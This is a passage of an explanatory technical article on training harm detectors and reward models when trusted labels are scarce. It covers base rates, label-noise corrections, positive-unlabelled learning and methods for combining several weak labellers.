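# Training harm detectors and reward models when few labels can be trusted

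## Harm detectors, reward models and the shortage of trusted labels

A harm detector is a classifier that scores requests to an AI system, or the system's outputs and actions, by how likely they are to be harmful. A reward model gives a response a numerical score, which developers use to train a language model or to pick the best of several outputs. Developers train both on labelled examples, but the people who can label the hard examples correctly are few and expensive. Most of the available data has cheap labels that may be wrong, or no labels at all. Long before language models existed, statisticians and computer scientists developed methods for combining a little good data with a lot of poor data.

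Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to install hidden tracking software on a former partner's phone. A detector gives the request a score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer sends any request that scores above 0.5 to a human reviewer, including this one. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a working detector of this type from the AI company Reflection. The detector reads a conversation and returns 14 scores, one for each category of harm.

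Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. One answer warns of bleeding and sends the user to a pharmacist. The other is friendly and well organised but wrongly states that the combination is safe. A good reward model might give the first answer 1.8 and the second −0.4. Only the gap between the scores matters, because the training data consist of pairs of answers with a label for the better one, and training pushes the better answer's score above the other's.

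### The data

Here *x* is an input and *y* is its true class, with *y* = 1 for harmful and *y* = 0 for harmless. For a reward model, *x* is a question with two answers and *y* records which answer is better. A trusted label is one that somebody has verified carefully enough to treat as correct, such as an expert's judgement after full review. A weak label, written *ỹ*, is cheap but may be wrong. It can come from a crowd worker, a rule such as a keyword filter, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label or score text. A "labeller" is any of these sources, human or machine. A developer typically has *n* trusted examples, a much larger number *N* of weakly labelled examples, and a pool of unlabelled ones.

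For the Reflection detector, a jury of LLM judges labelled 60,361 records, and a larger model supplied probabilities for another 106,978 unlabelled records. To check the jury, human annotators labelled 2,574 requests and 4,274 responses. The jury matched the majority of three annotators on 88% of the requests and 83% of the responses. The human labels are themselves majority votes, not full expert review.

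Reward models have the same layers of data on a larger scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers and sorted them into "gold" pairs that humans had verified, "silver" pairs that language models had labelled using the gold ones as a guide, and unverified pairs. They also found that human labels were more useful when annotators checked the answers carefully. Starting from a model with an average benchmark score of 71.0, they gained 0.4 points by adding data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers. The gain was 3.2 points when annotators were given written guidelines for each pair and had to use search engines to check facts and run code to check programs.

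### Thresholds and base rates

A detector of the kind above is a function *s*(*x*) that returns a score, together with a threshold *t*. It flags every case that scores at or above *t*. Two rates describe how well it does at a given threshold:

- Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

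Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, or at least lowers neither. Developers therefore often set the highest false positive rate they will accept and measure recall at that limit. On Reflection's own benchmark, its detector catches 78.6% of harmful requests when the threshold is set to flag at most 5% of harmless ones. The general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted with the same policy, comes within 0.3 points of the detector on F1, a common score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, but it catches only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% limit. Ovalle and colleagues attribute this to scores that bunch near 0 and 1, which leave a developer no useful place to move the threshold.

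How often a flag is correct depends on these two rates and on the base rate, *π*, which is the share of all cases that are harmful. If the Reflection figures held for 10,000 requests with a base rate of 1%, the detector would flag about 79 of the 100 harmful requests and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

Accuracy, the share of all cases classified correctly, is misleading here. The detector just described is right on about 95% of requests, but a detector that never flags anything is right on 99% of them while catching no harmful requests.

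The same arithmetic limits what expert review can find. If experts check 200 requests drawn at random at a 1% base rate, they will find two harmful ones on average. They have about a 13% chance (0.99^200) of finding none and about a 40% chance of finding at most one. A developer who pays for 200 careful labels may get only harmless examples, which can't be used to tell a detector that catches harmful requests from one that never flags anything.

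In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report a real case with almost exactly this base rate. They drew 600 conversations at random from 20,000 that users had held with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and clinicians found suicidal thinking or self-harm in six. The LLM judge under test had flagged all six, a recall of 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. The judge also flagged five of the other 594 conversations, so five of its 11 flags were wrong despite a false positive rate under 1%. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash, though the width of the confidence interval depends only on the counts.

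### Why trusted labels are scarce

The most obvious reason trusted labels are scarce is that expert time is expensive. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for attorneys who help train AI systems, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. At $400 an hour and fifteen minutes a case, 200 checks cost $20,000. If 1% of cases are harmful, finding 100 harmful examples by random review would take about 10,000 checks and cost $1 million. One expert also cannot judge every case fully. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient does have, and proposes using such partial answers as weak labels.

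Many harms are also far rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 200 messages would contain no such case about nine times in ten. OpenAI therefore supplements measurements on real traffic with test conversations selected to be difficult. This produces plenty of hard cases, but as the company notes, error rates on them do not represent ordinary use. The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out another problem with random review, which is that an auditor who sees almost entirely harmless data will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure.

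Labels also go out of date, because each one records whether something broke a particular policy, and when the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong. Fortune (2025) described how companies that adjusted the rules for a guardrail had to collect new examples to retrain it. Models that read the policy at the time of use partly solve this problem. OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for developers who have too few samples or fast-changing rules. However, OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform them. The Reflection results are consistent with this. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored more than ten points of F1 below the trained detector, though the benchmark was built around the policy that the detector had learned.

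The shortage of trusted labels is hardest to fix with money when people cannot judge the task reliably. OpenAI found that clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers in mental-health conversations as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts and tried to tell whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to carry out a task. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By majority vote, the volunteers recognised none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was deliberately hard and the volunteers saw only the text, so the result is evidence about review from transcripts, not review in general. However, many reviewers are given only transcripts.

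A popular idea is to break tasks that are hard to judge into smaller ones that a person can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that experts may still disagree about some of the pieces. Decomposition still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but how far this holds for AI safety research is an open question. Methods that rely on trusted labels therefore assume that those labels are correct, and this assumption is weakest where oversight matters most.

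### Random and systematic errors

The damage from wrong labels depends on the pattern of the mistakes. The basic quantity is the flip rate, the probability that a labeller mislabels a case of a given true class. This rate is *ρ*₊ for harmful cases and *ρ*₋ for harmless ones.

With random errors, the two rates are equal and every case is equally likely to be mislabeled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) uses the standard name for this, symmetric noise. With class-dependent errors, the rates differ but are constant within each class. For example, a cautious rater might wrongly flag 5% of harmless cases and miss 30% of harmful ones. With systematic errors, the chance of a mistake depends on the input in a pattern that a model can learn. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise and write the flip rates as functions of the input, *ρ*₊(*x*) and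 *ρ*₋(*x*).

A short formula shows why the distinction matters. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a case with input *x* is truly harmful. If the flip rates do not depend on *x*, the probability that its weak label reads "harmful" is

P(*ỹ* = 1 | *x*) = *ρ*₋ + (1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋) · *p*(*x*).

A flexible model trained on enough weak labels learns the left-hand side. If errors are random at a rate of 20%, the right-hand side becomes 0.2 + 0.6*p*(*x*), which passes one half exactly where *p*(*x*) does. With enough data, the model will flag the same cases as a model trained on true labels, so the errors only increase the number of examples it needs. For the cautious rater, the right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.65*p*(*x*), which reaches one half only when *p*(*x*) is about 0.69. The model still ranks cases in the right order, but a threshold of one half now misses some cases that are more likely harmful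 than not. A developer who knows the two flip rates can correct for this.

Collecting more labels does not correct systematic errors. If an LLM judge labels 90% of harmful requests as harmless whenever they are written as stories, a model trained on 100 such requests would estimate that they are labeled "harmful" 10% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points. With 10,000 requests, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, and the model would be more confident in the wrong answer. If the judge instead made random errors on 10% of requests, the estimate would approach 90% at the same rate, and more data would increase the model's confidence in the correct answer.

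Some patterns of error do less damage. Labellers make more mistakes on blurred images and ambiguous sentences, but a flip rate that climbs from 5% to 30% on hard cases still leaves most labels right. Mathematical work usually needs some limit of this sort. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires *ρ*₊(*x*) + *ρ*₋(*x*) to stay below 1 for every input, not just on average, so that every label carries some information. The judge that misses 90% of harmful stories would meet even this condition if it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, since 0.90 + 0.05 is less than 1. It would then label 10% of harmful stories and 5% of harmless ones "harmful", but a single threshold of one half for all requests would lose this difference because both rates fall below it.

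Real labelling errors seem more systematic than random. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the example, as the better model of annotation mistakes. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that most algorithms up to then had assumed no such dependence because it is hard to model. LLM judges can also make systematic errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares automatic evaluators with human labels on a benchmark of AI agents. One LLM judge passed 10 of the 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action prematurely, and it passed all 11 when its prompt included the full policy document. More labels from that judge would repeat the error. On whether agents had complied with policy, all four evaluators agreed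 with the human labels no better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to an early version of their reward model's training set, the resulting model did no better than the one they had started from, while curated pairs kept improving it. An earlier reward model of theirs chose the better answer in 72% of pairs whose answers matched in style, but in only 42% of pairs where the worse answer had the better style. The test does not show whether this preference for style came from the labels or from how the model generalised from them. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* agenda lists both possible causes, label error and generalisation error, as obstacles to reward modelling.

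Flip rates should be reported with the contamination rate, which is the share of cases with a given label that actually belong to the other class. When the base rate is low, the contamination rate can be large even if the flip rate is tiny. In the Ash sample, the judge's flip rate on harmless conversations was 0.8%, but 45% of its "harmful" labels were wrong, so the training data for a detector built on the flagged cases would include those errors.

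### What a guarantee promises

Some methods for such data guarantee a bound on error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions. The guarantee is usually that the learned classifier has an error rate of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. This form goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of "probably approximately correct" learning.

In the simplest case, a developer fixes 1,000 candidate detectors in advance and tests them on *n* random cases with trusted labels. A candidate whose true error rate exceeds *ε* gets all *n* right with probability at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−*εn*). The chance that at least one of the 1,000 has a true error rate above *ε* and still gets all *n* right is therefore at most 1,000 · e^(−*εn*). Setting this bound equal to *δ* gives *n* = (ln 1,000 + ln(1/*δ*))/*ε*. For *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, *n* is about 990. With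 95% probability, every candidate that makes no mistakes on those 990 cases has a true error rate of at most 1%.

The bound holds only if the labels are correct, the cases are drawn at random from the stream that the detector will face, and nobody adds candidates after seeing the results. It also covers only the overall error rate. If 1% of cases are harmful, a detector that never fires has an error rate of 1%, so a developer could obtain this guarantee and still have no evidence that the detector catches anything. The same bound on the miss rate would take about 990 *harmful* examples, and finding that many by random review would take about 99,000 checks.

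## Correcting for labels that are wrong at a known rate

If a labeller's mistakes depend only on the true class, two flip rates describe them fully: *ρ*₊, the fraction of harmful cases labelled harmless, and *ρ*₋, the fraction of harmless cases labelled harmful. With enough data, a developer who knows both rates can recover the detector that true labels would have produced. For some purposes, the developer does not need to know the rates.

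In practice the two rates can differ considerably. *Protect* (2025), a set of safety classifiers for businesses, used a "teacher" model to relabel its training data. The teacher changed about 21% of the labels, and most of the changes removed false positives, particularly in text. Since the teacher is itself a model, the 21% is the rate at which it disagreed with the original labels, not their error rate.

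### Flip rates and contamination rates

Let *α* be the contamination rate of the "harmful" labels, meaning the share of them that are wrong, and *γ* that of the "harmless" labels. With base rate *π*, the share of cases that receive the label "harmful" is

*q* = (1 − *ρ*₊)*π* + *ρ*₋(1 − *π*),

and Bayes' rule gives the conversion that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use:

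*α* = *ρ*₋(1 − *π*)/*q* and *γ* = *ρ*₊*π*/(1 − *q*).

An LLM judge with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has *ρ*₊ = 0.10 and *ρ*₋ = 0.05. If 1% of requests are harmful, then 100,000 requests include 1,000 harmful ones, and the judge flags 900 of those along with 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless ones. So 4,950 of its 5,850 flags are wrong, and *α* is about 85%. Only 100 of the 94,150 requests it passes are harmful, so *γ* is about 0.1%.

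The same judge on a test set that is half harmful would have an *α* of about 5%. Contamination rates depend on the base rate as well as on the labeller, so a developer cannot carry them over from a balanced test set to real traffic. (Flip rates can also change between settings, a problem for a later section.)

### Why balanced error survives wrong labels

Balanced error is the mean of a detector's miss rate *m* and its false positive rate *f*. It gives the two classes equal weight however rare one of them is. If 1% of examples are harmful, a detector that never flags anything has an ordinary error rate of 1% but a balanced error of 50%.

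Now measure the same detector against weak labels. Among cases with the label "harmful", a share 1 − *α* are truly harmful and the detector fails to flag *m* of those. The remaining share *α* are harmless, and it fails to flag 1 − *f* of them. The apparent miss rate is therefore

*m̃* = (1 − *α*)*m* + *α*(1 − *f*),

and by the same reasoning the apparent false positive rate is

*f̃* = (1 − *γ*)*f* + *γ*(1 − *m*).

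Adding the two lines and halving gives

error on weak labels = (1 − *α* − *γ*) × true error + (*α* + *γ*)/2,

or, turned round,

true error = [error on weak labels − (*α* + *γ*)/2] / (1 − *α* − *γ*).

Both errors here are balanced errors. As long as *α* + *γ* is below 1, the relation is a straight line with a positive slope, so the detector with the lowest error on the weak labels also has the lowest true error. The developer can find it without knowing *α*, *γ* or the base rate. Menon and colleagues show that the same holds for the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. They also give strong evidence that balanced error and AUC are essentially the only measures for which this holds under arbitrary contamination. For other measures, it holds only in special cases. For example, it holds for plain error when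 both flip rates equal the same *η* < 1/2, because error on the weak labels is then *η* + (1 − 2*η*) × true error. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this result to Angluin and Laird (1988).

The derivation's one assumption is that the detector's verdict and the weak label are independent once the true class is fixed. A detector that copied the judge exactly would have zero error on the judge's labels, but the lowest error the formula allows is (*α* + *γ*)/2, which is 42% in the example. As a rough check, if a detector has an error clearly below that floor on fresh weak labels, it has learned some of the judge's mistakes, and those mistakes must depend on the input.

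Wrong labels also make detectors harder to tell apart. In the example, 1 − *α* − *γ* is 0.153, so two detectors that differ by ten points in true balanced error differ by only 1.5 points on the weak labels. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap 6.5 times smaller takes about 43 times as many examples. In general, the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − *α* − *γ*)².

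Diochnos proves a version of this for equal flip rates. Suppose a developer picks the best of *H* candidates on weak labels, and one of the candidates is perfect. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen one has a true error below *ε* if the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2*H*/*δ*) / [*ε*²(1 − 2*η*)²].

Raising the flip rate from 10% to 40% multiplies the requirement by 16.

### When harm is rare

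The table applies the formulas to the same judge at four base rates. The lowest rate is OpenAI's estimate for messages with signs of suicidal thinking. The last column covers a different kind of data, which the next part explains.

| Base rate | Wrong among "harmful" labels (*α*) | Wrong among "harmless" labels (*γ*) | Data multiplier with the judge's labels | Data multiplier with verified harmful cases plus unlabelled data |
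|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 1.4 | 4 |
| 10% | 33% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 85% | 0.1% | 43 | 1.02 |
| 0.05% | 99% | 0.005% | 12,700 | 1.001 |

The multiplier applies to the number of examples with the scarcer label, not the number of requests collected. At a 1% base rate, an error-free labeller would need 10,000 random requests to produce 100 "harmful" labels. The judge has to produce about 4,300, but it flags nearly 6% of requests, so it needs about 73,000 requests. That is seven times as many, but they are all labelled by machine, whereas 10,000 expert checks would cost $1 million at the rates given earlier. A good judge's labels are therefore still good value at a 1% base rate, if its errors are independent of the input, but at 0.05% they are close to useless on their own.

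Measurements on such labels can also make a good detector look bad. A detector with a true recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag only 18% of the requests that the judge labels harmful, because most of those requests are harmless. A true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as 0.57. The measured false positive rate would barely change (5.1% instead of 5%), because the "harmless" labels are almost all correct.

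### Verified harmful cases and unlabelled data

Many developers have a file of confirmed harmful cases, from user reports or past incidents, and a large amount of unlabelled traffic. Positive-unlabelled learning trains on these two sources without any verified harmless cases. The simplest version treats all the unlabelled traffic as harmless. In the terms used above, the "harmful" labels are then all correct, so *α* = 0, and the "harmless" labels are wrong at the base rate, so *γ* = *π*. This method works better when harmful cases are rarer, whereas the judge's labels become much less reliable. At a base rate of 1%, the multiplier for this method is 1/0.99², or 1.02.

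A more careful version removes the error instead of ignoring it. Let *U* be the average loss on the unlabelled pool when every case counts as harmless, and let *P* be the average loss on the verified harmful cases when they too count as harmless. A share *π* of the pool is harmful, so *U* − *πP* estimates the part of the loss that comes from harmless cases, and no one has to identify a single one. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, analyse an estimator of this type. They assume that *π* is known, and they prove that its error bound is tighter than the bound for ordinary learning from both classes when

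*π*/√*n*₊ + 1/√*n*ᵤ < (1 − *π*)/√*n*₋,

where *n*₊, *n*₋ and *n*ᵤ are the numbers of verified harmful, verified harmless and unlabelled cases. A developer who found 100 harmful cases through 10,000 random checks would also have 9,900 verified harmless ones. By this condition, about 12,500 unlabelled cases would serve better than those 9,900. The comparison is between upper bounds on overall error, so it suggests which method will do better and does not settle it.

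The subtraction *U* − *πP* can fall below zero when a flexible model memorises its training data, although a real loss is never negative. The estimator in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017) prevents this. The base rate in the formula must also match the pool being used. If 10,000 requests contain 100 harmful ones and the developer moves 50 of those into the verified file, the remaining pool has a base rate of about 0.5%, not 1%. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), the first benchmark for such methods, corrects for this shift. It also found that many published algorithms use labelled negatives to choose between models, even though the methods are meant to work without them. This is a small obstacle for harm detection, because nearly every random check turns up a harmless case.

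Picking out unlabelled cases that look safe to call harmless can do worse than picking at random. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) tested a heuristic of this kind, and on most datasets the selected cases included more positives than a random draw would have. The worse the selection was, the further the method tended to fall short of an idealised "oracle" version (a rank correlation of 0.71).

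All of this assumes that the verified harmful cases look like the harmful cases in the pool, a standard assumption that *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls "selected completely at random". Files of past incidents rarely meet it. If experts only review what an existing filter has flagged, and the filter misses harmful requests written as stories, then all of those requests stay in the unlabelled pool and training treats them as harmless. The figure of 1.02 is meaningless for those requests, and the data can't be used to detect the gap. I would trust the method only for known harms.

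### Correcting the loss

Developers often need more than a low balanced error. They may want scores that they can read as probabilities, or the lowest overall number of mistakes, and for these purposes the flip rates matter. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the loss function so that the errors cancel on average. Let ℓ(*s*, 1) be the ordinary loss for a score *s* when the label is "harmful" and ℓ(*s*, 0) the loss when it is "harmless". The corrected losses are

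ℓ̃(*s*, 1) = [(1 − *ρ*₋) ℓ(*s*, 1) − *ρ*₊ ℓ(*s*, 0)] / (1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋),

ℓ̃(*s*, 0) = [(1 − *ρ*₊) ℓ(*s*, 0) − *ρ*₋ ℓ(*s*, 1)] / (1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋).

The cautious rater of the previous section misses 30% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. For this rater, a "harmful" label contributes 1.46 ℓ(*s*, 1) − 0.46 ℓ(*s*, 0) to the corrected loss, and a "harmless" label contributes 1.08 ℓ(*s*, 0) − 0.08 ℓ(*s*, 1). A truly harmful case is labeled "harmful" 70% of the time and "harmless" 30% of the time, so its average loss is exactly ℓ(*s*, 1), the loss that a correct label would have given. Corrected losses also exist for the comparisons used to train reward models.

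The guarantee needs no assumption about the true distribution of cases. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the trained model's expected loss on true labels exceeds that of the best model in its family by at most

4*L*ᵨ*R* + 2√(ln(1/*δ*)/2*n*).

Here *R* measures how easily the family can fit random labels, and *L*ᵨ is at most 2*L*/(1 − *ρ*₊ − *ρ*₋), where *L* is the steepest slope of the original loss. For the LLM judge the denominator is 0.85, which suggests that only 1.4 times as much data is needed, not 43 times. But this bound covers the average loss over all cases, and at a 1% base rate a ten-point rise in the miss rate adds only 0.1 points to overall error. A developer who cares about missed harm therefore needs a far tighter bound, which takes more data when harm is rare.

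Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method that keeps the ordinary loss and moves the threshold on the predicted weak label from one half to (1 − *ρ*₊ + *ρ*₋)/2, which is 0.375 for the cautious rater. Weighting the two kinds of mistake differently during training has the same effect and leaves a single number to tune. On synthetic data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

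### Estimating the flip rates

We can estimate a judge's flip rates by running it on trusted examples and counting its mistakes, but the estimates are imprecise when there are few harmful examples. If the judge misses two out of 20 verified harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for *ρ*₊ runs from 1% to 32%.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, get more out of a small trusted set:

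1. They train a model on the weak data to predict the weak label.
2. They run it on the trusted examples of each true class and average the probabilities that it returns. These averages are the estimated flip rates.
3. They train a second model whose output passes through the estimated rates before comparison with the weak labels. Trusted examples go in without correction.

If the flip rates depend only on the class and each input has one right answer, the judge has the same 90% chance of labeling each truly harmful request "harmful". A well-trained first model would learn this rate from the large weak dataset and return 0.90 for each of these requests, so a few trusted examples could be enough to estimate the rate precisely.

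In the experiments, the gain from correction depended heavily on the kind of noise. One task was to sort film reviews into two classes, with 5% of the data trusted. Averaged over eleven noise levels, correction lowered the error rate from 27.5% to 24.2% when the noise replaced labels with random ones, and from 50.2% to 24.9% when it flipped them to the other class. Much of the larger gain must come from the most extreme noise levels, because up to 100% of labels were flipped, and at that level an uncorrected model learns the classes in reverse.

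The test closest to machine labelling used labels from a weak image classifier that was right only 40% of the time. With 1% of the data trusted, correction reduced the error from 28.3% to 26.9%. With 10% trusted, it reduced the error from 25.9% to 19.2%. But on photographs of house numbers with some labels replaced at random and 1% of the data trusted, correction raised the average error from 25.5% to 28.1%.

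Hendrycks and colleagues also measured the effect of estimation error. On a task with 100 image classes and 5% trusted data, replacing the estimated rates with the true ones improved results by only 0.96 points. But their classes were equally common, and small errors in *ρ*₋ matter more when harm is rare. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests and the developer's estimate is 4%. Out of 100,000 requests, the correction then leaves 990 wrong "harmful" labels in place, compared with 900 correct ones. If the estimate is 6%, the corrected probability of harm for a plainly harmless request is −1.2%. Estimating *ρ*₋ to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 trusted harmless cases, which would cost $180,000 at the attorneys' rate used earlier.

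A wrong estimate of the error rates harms the ranking of cases less than the scores themselves. With class-dependent errors and a flexible model, it stretches or shifts the scores without changing the ranking. A developer who needs only a ranking can therefore skip the correction and set the threshold using trusted harmless cases.

Other methods estimate the rates from weak labels alone. Most look for "anchor points", inputs that certainly belong to one class, and estimate the flip rates from the predicted probabilities of the weak labels there. A bad prediction at a single anchor point can spoil the estimate. In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) instead select a group of cases in which as many weak labels as possible are "harmful", then count the labels in that group using held-out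 data. They give what they say is the first error bound for a finite sample. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the group's size, and the other grows with the share of harmless cases in the group. For two classes at 95% confidence, the first part is 14 percentage points with 400 selected cases and 2.7 with 10,000. If only 1% of requests are harmful, selecting 400 cases that are almost all harmful requires more than 40,000 weakly labelled requests.

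*Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (2026) notes that large networks can start to fit the wrong labels after they have learned the useful pattern, and that this late decline can occur even when the error rates are known exactly. The guarantees concern the best fit within a limited family of models, so they give little protection to a network that can memorise its training set.

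### When errors depend on the input

The corrections described so far fail if the labeller makes more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Suppose one harmful request in ten is written as a story. The judge catches 10% of the harmful stories and 99% of the other harmful requests, and it still wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests of every kind. Its overall recall is about 90%, so its average error rates are the same as the earlier judge's.

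Two detectors each have a false positive rate of 5%. Detector A catches 95% of ordinary harmful requests and 5% of harmful stories, for an overall recall of 86%. Detector B catches 90% of both. B has the lower true balanced error, 7.5% against 9.5%. But when balanced error is measured on the judge's labels, A has 43.2% and B has 43.5%, so a developer who minimises error on those labels will choose A. Correcting with the average flip rates doesn't help, because the averages are already accurate.

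The ranking of cases can also be wrong. A request that is certainly a harmful story has a 10% chance of a "harmful" label. An ordinary request that is only 20% likely to be harmful has about a 24% chance, so a model trained on these labels ranks the ordinary request higher. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad range of input-dependent noise preserves the ranking, and so the result for AUC still holds. The chance of a "harmful" label must keep rising as the true probability of harm rises. This can be true when borderline cases are mislabeled more often, but not when some kind of clearly harmful request is usually labeled harmless.

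Recent work adds to the evidence that language models' labelling errors depend on the input. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and models, cites work in which LLM judges' verdicts shift with the length of a response, the order of presentation and whether the judge is rating its own output. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns of consistent mistakes on certain topics and linguistic styles. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared class-dependent noise with noise from a language model by generating each ten times. The class-dependent errors were spread evenly over the cases in a class, whereas the language model's errors fell repeatedly on the same cases.

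Methods for spotting and discarding wrong labels are not dependable. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* built 90 test settings by degrading inputs, for example by blurring images, and having a pool of classifiers label the results. Two popular methods, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed in these settings in ways they did not when imperfect raters made errors at similar rates. Both methods tend to treat labels that are easy for a network to fit as correct, and consistent mistakes are easy to fit. The benchmark covers only images and tables, so the size of the effect for harmful text is unknown. However, de Juan and colleagues point to experiments in which methods that assume class-dependent noise worked well even though the noise varied between inputs.

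One remedy is to split the data into groups and estimate a separate flip rate for each, a model that Diochnos lists as constant-partition noise. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* instead lets the rates vary continuously. It estimates them from a small audited set of cases that have both trusted and weak labels, then corrects a weak label only where the evidence exceeds a safety margin. Cases inside the margin go to experts or receive provisional labels that are repeatedly resampled during training. The margin is needed because errors in the estimated rates, when applied to the large dataset, can make the classifier worse than one trained on the audited cases alone.

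Both remedies need trusted examples of every kind of input on which the labeller behaves differently, and splitting into groups also requires the developer to know what the groups are. With 20 verified harmful requests drawn at random, a developer would expect to have about two harmful stories to estimate the judge's flip rate on stories.

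## Combining several unreliable labellers

Estimating a single labeller's flip rates requires trusted labels or inputs whose class is certain. When several labellers judge the same cases, their flip rates can instead be estimated from how often they agree. Labellers who make independent mistakes seldom agree on a wrong answer, so one who often agrees with the others is probably accurate. This reasoning fails when labellers tend to make the same mistakes, as LLM judges do.

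### Patient records and labelling rules

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records. They wanted to know how often each observer made mistakes when nobody knew the true answers. Their method starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's error rates, using the current guesses as the truth.
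2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label for every case, so that accurate labellers count for more.

The process stops when the estimates stop changing. These final estimates may be wrong, because the method guarantees only a local maximum, as *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) points out.

In data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, the labellers are short rules that people write. One rule might flag any request that names a known spyware product, and another might pass any request for a recipe. A rule can abstain, so it can be precise without covering many cases. A statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy and merges the rules' votes into a probability for each case. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities, and the classifier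 can learn from features that no rule uses.

*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) tested whether experts' time is better spent writing rules than labelling. Participants had two and a half hours to write rules for finding mentions of married couples in news articles, with a small labelled set to try them on. Models trained on their rules averaged an F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for models trained on about seven hours' worth of hand labels.

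Weighting the rules by their estimated accuracies can help a great deal. On the same kind of task, *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reached an F1 of 49.6 with this weighting and 19.3 with a simple majority vote. The gain was only four points on spam comments, where spam made up about half the data.

### Estimating accuracy from three labellers

Fu and colleagues replace the repeated steps with a formula that needs only three labellers at a time. Code "harmful" as +1 and "harmless" as −1, and let *λᵢ* be the vote of labeller *i*. The product *λᵢy* is +1 when the labeller is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

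*aᵢ* = 2 × accuracy − 1.

A labeller with 80% accuracy has *a* = 0.6, and a coin flip has *a* = 0.

Suppose that the two classes are equally common, that each labeller is equally accurate on both, and that errors are independent once the true class is fixed. Since *y*² = 1, the product of two votes *λ₁λ₂* equals (*λ₁y*)(*λ₂y*). Independence means that the average of this product is the product of the averages:

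*E₁₂* = *a₁a₂*.

The developer can measure *E₁₂* without any true labels, because it is just the share of cases on which the two labellers agree minus the share on which they disagree. Two labellers give one equation with two unknowns. A third labeller gives three equations with three unknowns, and dividing out *a₂* and *a₃* leaves

*a₁* = √(*E₁₂E₁₃*/*E₂₃*).

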